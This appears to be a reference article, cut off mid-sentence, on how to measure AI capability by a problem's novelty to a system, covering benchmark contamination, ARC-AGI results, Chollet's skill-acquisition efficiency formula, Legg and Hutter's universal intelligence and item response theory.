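# Novelty to the System as a Measure of AI Capability and Danger

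## What it means for a problem to be new to a system

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a problem is new to a system when it is unlike anything in the system's training data or built-in knowledge. Newness is a matter of degree and varies between systems. Developers more often grade problems by how hard people find them, assuming that a system that can do hard things can also do easy ones. The two ways of grading can give different results for a single language model, as they do for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

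The hard problem comes from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The task is to find the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. There are 15 divisors, so there are $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ subsets. A subset fails if it contains no multiple of 81 ($2^{12}$ subsets) or no multiple of 25 ($2^{10}$ subsets), and $2^8$ subsets contain neither. That leaves 32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904 subsets that succeed. The probability is 27,904/32,768, which reduces to 109/128. The required answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator, 237.

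Claude Opus 4.5 correctly reached 27,904 but then subtracted 1 for the empty set, which the count had already excluded. This made its fraction 27,903/32,768, which does not reduce, so the final sum should have been 27,903 + 32,768 = 60,671, but the model wrote that it was 237.

Anthropic printed this transcript in the model's system card, the report published with a new release, and took it as a sign of memorization. It had found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data, despite filters meant to remove them. Anthropic warned that this material may have inflated the model's average score of 92.77% on the exam without tools. Because the slip was small, the transcript is weak evidence about whether the model could solve such problems, but it is good evidence that the answer to this one did not come from the working.

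The easy problem is a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to another grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, and official scoring uses puzzles that the organisers keep private. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% of them. More than 400 people have tried ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, reports scores of 60% for the average person and 100% for expert panels. A puzzle takes a person about five minutes. The model therefore scored below the average person on puzzles that need no schooling, even though it did very well on a contest that most adults would fail.

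A later model gave a more extreme result. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, since the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Some of that gap came from the harness rather than from novelty. The harness is the software around a model during a test, and it determines what the model sees, remembers and can do. The score tripled when OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and condense long records.

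Such gaps can also close quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people can solve all the games in that set, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a special test setup, and the best competition entry on the older grid puzzles scored 91.25%. Either the systems had become better at handling unfamiliar problems, or these puzzles had become familiar to them. We cannot tell which from the scores alone, because of how a model learns.

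### How a language model learns

A language model is a computer program with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which developers set in stages. In pretraining they feed the program an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the program computes a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Written out, the procedure reduces the sum

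$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. This sum does not distinguish recall from understanding. If an examination question and its solution both occur in the text, storing the solution lowers the sum, and so does learning the method behind it.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. It turns a program that only continues text into one that responds to requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training then makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answers.

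Through reinforcement learning, a model can also train on a great deal of material that no person wrote. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of some kind, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that led to them, millions of times over. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened with its own grid puzzles, intentionally or not. So a puzzle may not be new to a model even if it has never appeared on the internet.

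Researchers use the term "prior" for the knowledge or assumptions a system has before it starts a task. A language model's prior includes everything training has stored in its parameters. Those parameters don't change in ordinary use, so the model approaches each new problem with the same prior and whatever the user provides.

### Memorization, generalization and the held-out set

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) credits benchmarks with much of the progress in AI, because every system faces the same test and the test is inexpensive to repeat. But because the tasks are fixed, a system can also memorize them.

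Suppose a program trains on a thousand addition sums. It might store every sum with its answer, or it might learn to add columns and carry. Both versions would score 100% on those thousand sums, but only the second would also get other sums right. It generalizes, meaning that it handles cases that differ from those it met before. The first version has memorized the sums, so it can only recall stored answers. Generalization can be narrow or broad. A program that adds any pair of two-digit numbers correctly but makes mistakes with three-digit numbers generalizes narrowly.

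To test a system on problems that are new to it, researchers use a held-out set, a group of test items kept from the system, and ideally from its developers, until the test. This works only if the items differ in substance from the training data. If a program has stored the answers to a thousand sums, including 5 + 7 but not 7 + 5, then 7 + 5 is absent from its training data, but the program can answer it with little more than memory.

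For real models, the distance between test and training is harder to judge. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but did no training specifically for its successor, ARC-AGI-2. On private puzzles it had not seen, the model scored 80.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Practice with the format may explain part of the gap, but the newer puzzles are also harder. People need about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2.

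### Three meanings of "novel"

Writers on AI call a problem or idea "novel" in at least three senses. It can be new to the system, as above. It can be new to the user, meaning that the user could not solve or produce it without the system, whether or not others know how. And it can be new to the world, meaning that nobody has solved, made or published it before.

| Problem | New to the system | New to the user | New to the world |
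|---|---|---|---|
| Examination question with its solution in the training data | No | Yes, for most people | No |
| Private ARC-AGI-2 puzzle | Largely | Often not | No, its makers know the answer |
| Manufacturing secret of a single firm | Yes | Yes, outside the firm | No |
| First proof of an open conjecture | Yes, though single steps may be familiar | Yes | Yes |

The philosopher Margaret Boden made a similar distinction about human creativity. A P-creative idea (P for psychological) is a surprising and valuable idea that is new to the person who has it, however many people had it earlier. An H-creative idea (H for historical) is a P-creative idea that, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had before. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl is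 no less creative because Shakespeare had the idea first. His priority matters to a historian of literature, but a psychologist will want to know how she came up with the idea.

Boden adds that the girl deserves less credit if an adult had been talking around the topic with her and had mentioned one or more of the key ideas. To judge whether the idea was new to her, one has to know what she had heard. For a language model, this means knowing what its training data contained, including partial hints.

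The parallel is limited because Boden's terms apply to ideas that someone produces, and they require those ideas to be surprising and valuable. Novelty to the system is a property of the problem the system faces, and the answer may be quite dull. The senses can also be hard to tell apart. A complete first proof cannot have been in the training data, because nobody had written it, but all the techniques it combines may have been there.

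### Why tests for people assume no practice

Psychologists were trying to separate ability from acquired knowledge long before language models existed. In 1943 Raymond Cattell proposed that adults have two kinds of mental capacity. Fluid ability is, in Cattell's words, "a purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations", and it applies to new material as well as old. Crystallized ability consists of habits "long established in a particular field", which were originally formed through fluid ability but no longer depend on it. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, argues from the two men's letters that Cattell took the idea from the psychologist Donald Hebb and renamed it.

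Hebb came to this idea by studying patients with brain injuries. After surgeons removed his right temporal lobe, one man scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on a series of nonverbal tests, one of which he failed completely. An examiner who gave only the language tests would have found nothing wrong. Hebb observed that in healthy children, abilities mature at about the same rate, so a single overall score is useful, but injury can impair some abilities and spare others. A language model doesn't develop as a child does, and there is no reason to expect its stored knowledge and its handling of new material to improve at the same rate.

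Cattell and his colleagues also set down what goes into a score on an intelligence test. In the formula that Brown reprints, a performance $P$ is

$$P = G + dG + c + t + f + f_v + e + K.$$

Here $G$ is inherited general ability and $dG$ is what the environment has added to it. The term $c$ is how close the person's culture is to that of the test, and $t$ is familiarity with tests, or "test sophistication". The rest are temporary changes in ability ($f$) and in will and interest ($f_v$), chance error ($e$) and special abilities ($K$). A tester who wants to know $G + dG$ has to keep the other terms small, or at least similar for everyone. Testers usually deal with $t$ by keeping the questions secret and assuming that nobody has practised them.

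People's test scores rise with practice. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (2025), a review of computer-written test questions, puts the average gain from retaking an identical test at 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations, or about six points on the common IQ scale. The gain is 0.22 to 0.23 when the second test is a different version, but often almost as large as for an identical test if only the surface of the questions changes. *Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* lists three possible causes: a real improvement in the ability, tricks and remembered answers that work only on that test, and growing familiarity with the material. Only a real improvement leaves the second score as valid as the first. *Upon Repeated Reflection*, a study of people who had seen the same short reasoning test many times online, cites evidence that coaching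 can raise aptitude scores without improving the ability itself.

A tester can tolerate an error of six IQ points, but $t$ has no comparable limit for a language model, because the model was trained on much of the internet, including past exams and worked solutions. The term also differs between models, and outsiders can seldom estimate it because most developers don't publish their training data. Olmo 3's developers do, and Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that this data contained near-equivalents of 76% of the problems in one programming benchmark and of every problem in another.

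Chollet argues that skill at chess is fair evidence of intelligence in a person, even one who has practised for years. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that serve for other things too. But an engineer can give a program the same skill by writing in enough knowledge or supplying enough games, and the program may be able to do nothing else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills.

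Scores on familiar problems are still useful. Chollet grants that skill at a task is the right thing to measure when that task is all anyone wants from the system. A firm that needs its invoices sorted can test a model on invoices, and has little reason to care how much of the result is recall. This reasoning does not apply when a system has to handle situations its makers did not plan for. The question about capability is therefore when to judge a system by problems that are new to it, and when to judge it by problems that people find hard.

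The other question is which dangers grow with a system's ability to handle the unfamiliar, and whether the capability thresholds at which developers promise stronger safeguards measure that ability. A model that only recalls published methods can still help someone do harm they could not do before, because those methods may be new to the user. Other dangers seem to require more than recall. Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *The voyage of novelty*, observes that people want advanced AI to help them understand things they do not yet understand, and that nobody knows how control over a mind holds up as the mind takes in ideas that are new to it and to its makers.

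## Defining intelligence as efficiency at learning new tasks

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* turns the idea of novelty to the system into a formula. Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". This efficiency depends on what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed, and how far the task goes beyond that experience. Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests. Following his definition, ARC Prize describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that learns as efficiently as people do.

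### How developers can buy skill

Chollet's comparison of chess players and chess programs shows that a developer can raise a system's skill at a known task without making it better at learning. ARC Prize calls this "buying" skill with priors or training data. Training data can raise skill this way because, with enough examples, almost every new case closely resembles a stored one.

Chollet's example of skill gained from large amounts of data is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players in 2019. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days reliable ways to win. The program could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Its win against champions is strong evidence of skill at the game as trained, but we can't infer much from it about how the program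 would play with an unfamiliar character.

To interpret a score, a tester has to know the system's priors and experience. Chollet wants testers to control for both, either by measuring them or by holding them equal across the systems they compare.

### Who has to find the situation new?

When an engineer has put knowledge into a system, it is unclear whose experience a test of generalization should go beyond. Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalization, the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered, from developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

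Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photographs of cats and dogs and writes fixed rules for telling them apart. The program has learned nothing, so every photograph is new to it. Under the system-centric standard, even the thousand photographs the engineer studied would test the program's generalization. Under the developer-aware standard, only photographs the engineer hasn't studied would test it, because that standard in effect treats the engineer as part of the system.

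Chollet also grades generalization by how much uncertainty a system can cope with.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty | A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a known kind, after many examples | A classifier that sorts unseen pictures of cats and dogs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
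| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Humans, and possibly some other animals |

The noughts-and-crosses program never makes a mistake, but it ranks at the bottom of the scale because its author could establish in advance that it would always work. In 2019 Chollet thought machine learning had so far dealt almost entirely with local generalization.

The developer-aware standard is harder to apply to a language model than to hand-written rules. No developer has read all the training text, so a question can be new to every developer but familiar to the model. Conversely, developers who train a model on machine-made puzzles in the style of a test have anticipated the test's private puzzles, even if the training data doesn't include them.

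### Task, system and skill program

The formal part of the paper describes learning as an exchange between a task and an intelligent system. A task has a current state, a rule that produces situations, a scoring rule, and a rule for updating the state after each response. In chess, a situation is a position on the board and a response is a move. The scoring rule returns a score and feedback, which may reveal the score fully, partly or not at all.

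The intelligent system also has a state and a rule for updating it. Its third component is a procedure that produces skill programs, which take a situation and return a response. A skill program can have a working memory, and it represents what the system can do at the task at a given moment.

Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The task produces a situation.
2. The system produces a skill program, which responds to the situation.
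3. The task scores the response and returns feedback.
4. The system and the task both update their states.

When training ends, the system outputs a final skill program. The evaluation runs that program on a separate series of situations, without further input from the system. Skill is the program's average total score over all possible evaluations. The tester also sets a threshold, $\theta$, above which a program counts as having solved the task.

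Chollet attributes skill to the skill program and intelligence to the system that produced it. In his example, the intelligent system is a training algorithm for games, and the skill program is the finished network that plays one game.

### Counting information in bits

Chollet measures priors and experience on one scale using algorithmic information theory, which defines the information in a string of symbols as the length of the shortest program that prints it. This length, $H(s)$, is small for a million alternating zeros and ones, since a one-line loop prints them. For a million coin flips, it is almost certainly about a million bits. The relative version, $H(s_1 \mid s_2)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $s_1$ given $s_2$ as input. That program is short if $s_2$ contains most of the information needed to print $s_1$.

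Programs are themselves strings, so $H$ can also measure how much one program helps in writing another. Let $\mathrm{Sol}$ be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation, and $\mathrm{TrainSol}$ the shortest one that does as well as possible on the training situations. The generalization difficulty of the task is

$$GD = \frac{H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid \mathrm{TrainSol})}{H(\mathrm{Sol})}.$$

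Suppose a robot trains only on doors that open when pushed. The shortest program that works in training is "push". If the evaluation includes doors that must be pulled, the program needs an addition, and $GD$ is the size of that addition as a share of the full solution. If "push" is enough in the evaluation too, $GD$ is zero. The simplest program that fits the training situations can generalize badly because it leaves out everything they did not require, including things that would have helped later.

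This version of $GD$ ignores what the developer built in. The developer-aware version adds the system's initial state, $IS_0$, to what is already given:

$$GD_{IS} = \frac{H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid \mathrm{TrainSol}, IS_0)}{H(\mathrm{Sol})}.$$

Priors are the share of the solution that the initial state already accounts for:

$$P = \frac{H(\mathrm{Sol}) - H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid IS_0)}{H(\mathrm{Sol})}.$$

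Only relevant knowledge counts. A chess program's store of opening moves adds nothing to its priors about driving.

Experience is the relevant information that training offers, counted one step at a time:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(\mathrm{Sol})} \sum_t \big[ H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid IS_t) - H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid IS_t, \mathrm{data}_t) \big].$$

Here $IS_t$ is the system's state at step $t$ and $\mathrm{data}_t$ is the data it receives at that step. Irrelevant data and facts the system has already absorbed add nothing to its experience. A fact it failed to absorb the first time counts again when it appears again, so a slow learner accumulates more experience than a fast one from the same lessons.

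### The formula and the place of novelty in it

The intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is then

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}} \right].$$

The sum is over the curricula $C$ (possible courses of training) that bring the system up to the threshold $\theta_T$ on task $T$, and $p_C$ is the probability of each curriculum. A system that reaches the threshold only half the time therefore gets roughly half the credit. The weight $\omega_T$ is the value the tester places on the task. Each task contributes more when its generalization difficulty is high, and less when the system had a lot of relevant information, from any source.

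The priors term, $P$, reflects novelty to the system most directly. $1 - P$ equals $H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid IS_0)/H(\mathrm{Sol})$, the share of the solution that the system lacks at the start. This share is a matter of degree and differs between systems. It does not depend on wording, so if a model has stored the solution to an examination question, $P$ stays high when the question is rephrased. Novelty also affects the experience term, which counts only information that is still new to the system when it arrives, and the developer-aware generalization difficulty.

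A small example shows how much these terms matter. Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and the best training-time program leaves 400 of those bits to be found, so $GD = 0.4$. System A starts with 100 relevant bits ($P = 0.1$) and gets 400 more in training ($E = 0.4$). System B starts with 900 ($P = 0.9$) and gets 100 ($E = 0.1$). Both reach the same skill. With a generalization difficulty of 0.4 for both, the terms are

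$$\frac{0.4}{0.1 + 0.4} = 0.8 \quad \text{for A}, \qquad \frac{0.4}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.4 \quad \text{for B}.$$

This calculation overstates B's term, however, because it uses the version of $GD$ that ignores the system, while Chollet's formula uses the developer-aware one. B's initial state leaves only 100 bits of the solution unexplained, and also giving B the training-time program cannot increase that number by more than a small constant. B's generalization difficulty is therefore at most 0.1, and its term at most 0.1/1.0 = 0.1. A's generalization difficulty can still be 0.4, which leaves its term at 0.8. The ratio of A's term to B's rises from two to at least eight, because a prior both raises the denominator and limits the numerator.

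### Which part of a language model is the learner?

To apply the formula to a language model, one must first decide what counts as the system. If the system is the whole training procedure, as in Chollet's example of the game-playing network, then the text of the internet is experience, and the finished model is a skill program, with skill but no intelligence of its own to measure. If the system is the finished model, then everything it learned in training is a prior, and its experience is whatever the user gives it. The ARC-AGI puzzles fit the second choice, since they test a finished model.

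Some theorists object to a definition under which a system could know a great deal and have no intelligence. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a language model with fixed parameters and no randomness that consistently answers the problems of some domain correctly. The paper argues that this model cannot learn but is intelligent in that domain, and that Chollet's efficiency is a separate dimension. A model with fixed parameters can still pick up a new rule from examples in its prompt, which makes it a less clear example, but the distinction between competence and efficiency at learning still holds. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) treats it as the difference between a stock and a flow, and defines efficiency as useful structure gained per unit of energy dissipated. A deployed system that has stopped learning gains nothing, so its current efficiency is zero, although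 its stock of useful structure may be large.

Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system learns new tasks, whereas a benchmark for processing invoices measures how well the system can already do that task. A critic who complains that the formula leaves out existing ability is right, but the omission is deliberate.

### Nobody can compute the formula exactly

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue with a fictional former student, the logician Yuri Gurevich likes the idea that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but he finds Chollet's mathematics unconvincing and notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it.

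One complaint is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Chollet relies on a standard result that changing the language changes $H$ by no more than a constant. But generalization difficulty is a ratio, and adding a constant to both the numerator and the denominator can change it greatly. In Gurevich's example, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 100, so the difficulty is 0.01 and the task requires almost no generalization. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the difficulty of the same task becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is close to the maximum of 1.

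The example is extreme, and the effect shrinks as programs get longer. With programs of 4 million and 10 million bits, the same change of language moves the ratio only from 0.40 to 0.45. But the rules in Chollet's own grid puzzles take only a few lines to write down, so they are more sensitive to the choice of language. Chollet partly answers this problem by assuming one fixed machine for all the programs. Gurevich accepts that one could choose a language with as little built-in information as possible and stick to it, but the paper doesn't choose one.

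The other complaint would remain even then, because no program can compute $H$ for every string. Gurevich gives a short proof that no program can even approximate it to within a fixed error. Finding a program that produces a string shows that $H$ is at most that program's length, but a shorter one may exist. This is worse for a ratio than for a single number, since overestimating the numerator raises the ratio and overestimating the denominator lowers it.

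A further difficulty is that $H$ ignores running time. If a conjecture has a proof, a short program can find it by checking all possible proofs in order of length until one works. The program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but because it is short, the proof contains little information by this measure beyond the statement of the conjecture. The measure therefore leaves out the effort of finding the proof, which is what makes an open problem hard. Chollet mentions that computation, time, energy and risk could be included, but leaves them out to concentrate on information. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which applies the idea to living things, divides the skill gained by the sum of terms for data, energy, development and time. Using that version requires deciding how to weight these terms against each other, such as how many joules to count as equal to one example.

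Researchers have tried to replace the uncomputable parts with quantities they can estimate. Like Chollet, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, treat difficulty as the information a task requires beyond what the training data provides. They imagine a very large set of candidate solutions, keep those that fit the training data, and ask what fraction of these also do well on new data. The difficulty is the negative logarithm of that fraction. If one in 1,024 of the candidates that fit the training data also does well on new data, the learner needs another $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits from a source other than the training data, such as a well-chosen architecture.

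Boopathy and colleagues estimate that recognizing handwritten digits is easier than sorting small photographs into ten classes, which is easier than classifying images in ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They also estimate that learning to sort simple images from only a few examples is harder than classifying complex images with plenty of data. These orderings are plausible, but the estimates assume, for example, that each class of data lies on its own sphere, and they are meant to show general trends rather than precise values. The measure describes a task and its training data without reference to any one model, so it is closest to the numerator of Chollet's fraction. Boopathy and colleagues also use it to compare how much different model architectures contribute to solving a task, which is one part of a system's priors. But a language model's priors also include whatever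 it stored in training, which a comparison of architectures alone does not capture.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) accounts for running time with a measure that the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed in 1973. The measure adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a short program that runs forever no longer counts as simple. Hernández-Orallo uses a small language model as the programming language and English instructions as the programs. "The kings and queens of England" is therefore a short program, which it would not be on a machine with no built-in information about England. Across twelve models, scores fell as the estimated difficulty of the items rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

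The estimates are again upper limits, because finding the shortest instruction is intractable. How short an instruction can be also depends on the reference model's knowledge, which is the same for every system tested. The measure can therefore show that an item is hard given common human culture, but not that it is new to one model and familiar to another.

Hernández-Orallo writes that the formalism "plays no operative role" in Chollet's own test. People designed most of the puzzles by hand and calibrated their difficulty on people. Chollet largely concedes this in the 2019 paper, where he lists the lack of a measure of generalization difficulty among the test's weaknesses and suggests estimating it from human performance. That would bring back the human scale of difficulty. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) uses a newer proxy for learning efficiency, based on how few actions a player needs in an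 unfamiliar game. The number of actions gives a rough idea of experience, but a system with years of practice at similar games would also need few actions, so the organisers still have to control for priors by keeping the games unfamiliar.

Gurevich concludes that the mathematics can serve as motivation and inspiration, which is how most writers use algorithmic information theory. Chollet's text fits this view, because it presents the framework's main value as a change in how researchers think about and evaluate AI. On this reading, the formula is a list of things a good test has to control for. Researchers can use it to criticize a benchmark, but not to determine which of two models is more intelligent.

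### Somebody has to choose the tasks

The formula averages over a scope of tasks, each with its own weight, and the systems being compared don't determine the scope or the weights. Suppose system A has a term of 0.8 on grid puzzles and 0.2 on drafting contracts, and system B has 0.4 and 0.5. With equal weights of 1, A averages 0.50 and B 0.45. If the tester doubles the weight on contracts, A averages 0.60 and B 0.70.

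Chollet accepts this and calls the weights subjective, but argues that any measure of intelligence has to favour some tasks. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible tasks. Chollet favours tasks within human experience and recommends comparing systems only on a scope of tasks they share.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that this makes the definition anthropocentric, which is a problem for comparing humans and machines neutrally. Chen also points out that learning curves can cross. One student may learn quickly until reaching 90% and then slow down, while another starts slowly and overtakes the first near the end. Chollet's formula can rank the two students because it includes a threshold, but thresholds of 80% and 95% can give opposite rankings.

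The choice of definition can have consequences outside research. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, testing it against five families of definitions with evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the performance-based family supported the claim, and Chollet's was among the four that did not. Aguilera Briones argues that such definitions measure different quantities, so more evidence about the systems won't make them agree, and that a government should ask who wrote a definition and who benefits from the conclusion it supports. Those questions apply to learning efficiency too, since the organisation that promotes the definition also chooses the puzzles used to measure it.

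The computer scientist Leslie Valiant raised a more basic doubt when Gurevich asked for an opinion. Valiant agreed that Chollet has a model but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Valiant thinks people use the word "intelligence" too broadly for any model to match it well. Still, systems differ in how much relevant information they need to gain a new ability, and that difference matters whether or not it should be called intelligence.

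### Knowledge lowers the score

In the example of A and B, both systems can do the task equally well, but B receives at most an eighth of A's credit because it already knew most of the solution. By the same logic, an adult may receive less credit than a child. Chen cites evidence that children learn better than adults and concludes that, under this definition, human intelligence would decline with age, which is not how people use the word.

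Part of this criticism is mistaken. Chen describes the definition as assuming unlimited data and computing power, but in Chollet's formula, using more relevant data to reach the same skill lowers the score. Another of Chen's counterexamples, a machine that memorizes hundreds of thousands of items in a short time, does not score highly for doing so, because the formula measures skill per unit of information, not speed. The remaining objection is that experience turns into priors as a person or a machine learns, and those priors then lower the learner's score on every task where they help.

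Chollet acknowledges that efficiency at learning new tasks is the wrong measure for a buyer who wants only one task done, such as a firm with invoices to sort.

The same holds for some dangers. Suppose A and B can both break into a company's network, A by working out the weaknesses from a few hints and B because its training data described them. The company is equally exposed to both, so a safety test that gave B a low score for inefficient learning would be a bad test. If the company then moves to software that is new to both systems, their past break-ins are no longer a good guide to whether they will succeed. B's stored methods may or may not work on the new software. A has already shown that it can find weaknesses from a few hints, so the company has more reason to expect A to get in again.

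## Measuring difficulty on a fixed scale

Chollet's formula rates system A far above system B, although both can break into the same company's network. A fixed scale of difficulty would give them equal scores. Such a scale ranks tasks from easy to hard in the same order for every system, and scores each system by the hardest tasks it can complete, regardless of what it knew beforehand. Most published comparisons of AI systems work this way.

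### Universal intelligence

The most general fixed scale comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted a measure that could apply equally to people, dogs, flies and chatbots. An IQ score would not work because it only ranks a person against a population, and the population of machines keeps changing.

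An environment, in their sense, is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. They include every environment whose behaviour a computer can describe and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $E$ is the set of environments, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, the same kind of quantity as Chollet's $H$. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. A reward of 0.2 in the first adds 0.025 to the agent's score, while the maximum reward of 1 in the second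 adds less than 0.001.

Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ produces those four numbers followed by 58, but test-makers expect 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that, on average, also prefer the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

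The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. In a complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does, even doing nothing is optimal.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score under this measure because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter place it below a simple program that records which actions have earned rewards, since that program can exploit some regularity almost anywhere. They also note that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still play well if someone changed the rules, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. The measure's breadth therefore penalizes narrow specialization, which is part of what novelty does in Chollet's measure.

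But the universal intelligence measure has no term for priors. Its weights add up to a finite total, so a finite list of simple environments carries nearly all of the weight. An agent whose maker had stored a good strategy for each of these would score well, provided it could tell which environment it was in. Nobody can run the full test, because no program can compute $K$. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

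### Item response theory

Psychologists have a more practical way to build a scale, which starts from test results. Item response theory gives each test-taker an ability and each test item a difficulty, as two numbers on the same line. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a test-taker of ability $a$ solves an item of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}.$$

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each further point of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

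| | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System of ability 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| System of ability 2 | 95% | 73% | 27% |

A statistician estimates the systems' abilities and the items' difficulties by finding the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. Two systems' scores can be compared even if the systems didn't take all the same items, as long as enough other results link those items. The research group Epoch AI uses this method to combine many benchmarks into one index of capability.

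The Rasch model puts items in the same order of difficulty for everyone, and memorization breaks that order. The system of ability 1 should solve about one of ten items of difficulty 3. If it has stored the answers to five, it will solve those five and 12% of the others, or 5.6 on average. From that score alone, a statistician would estimate its ability at 3.24 and expect it to solve 56% of new items of the same difficulty, but it would solve only 12%. A system that solves hard items but fails easy ones may have memorized answers. But if every system has stored the same five answers, those items will look easy.

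Systems can also differ for reasons other than memorization. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable scores 167. A software firm that chose by the overall index would therefore pick the model that is weaker at software engineering.

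### METR's time horizon

Scores from item response theory have no natural unit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, provides one by measuring difficulty in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

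METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks that a program can score. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the set that METR used until May 2026, which had 228 tasks and typically about four human attempts at each. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, using the geometric mean. For 29% of the tasks it lacks usable times and relies on an expert's value instead. It then runs each model on the tasks several times and fits the curve

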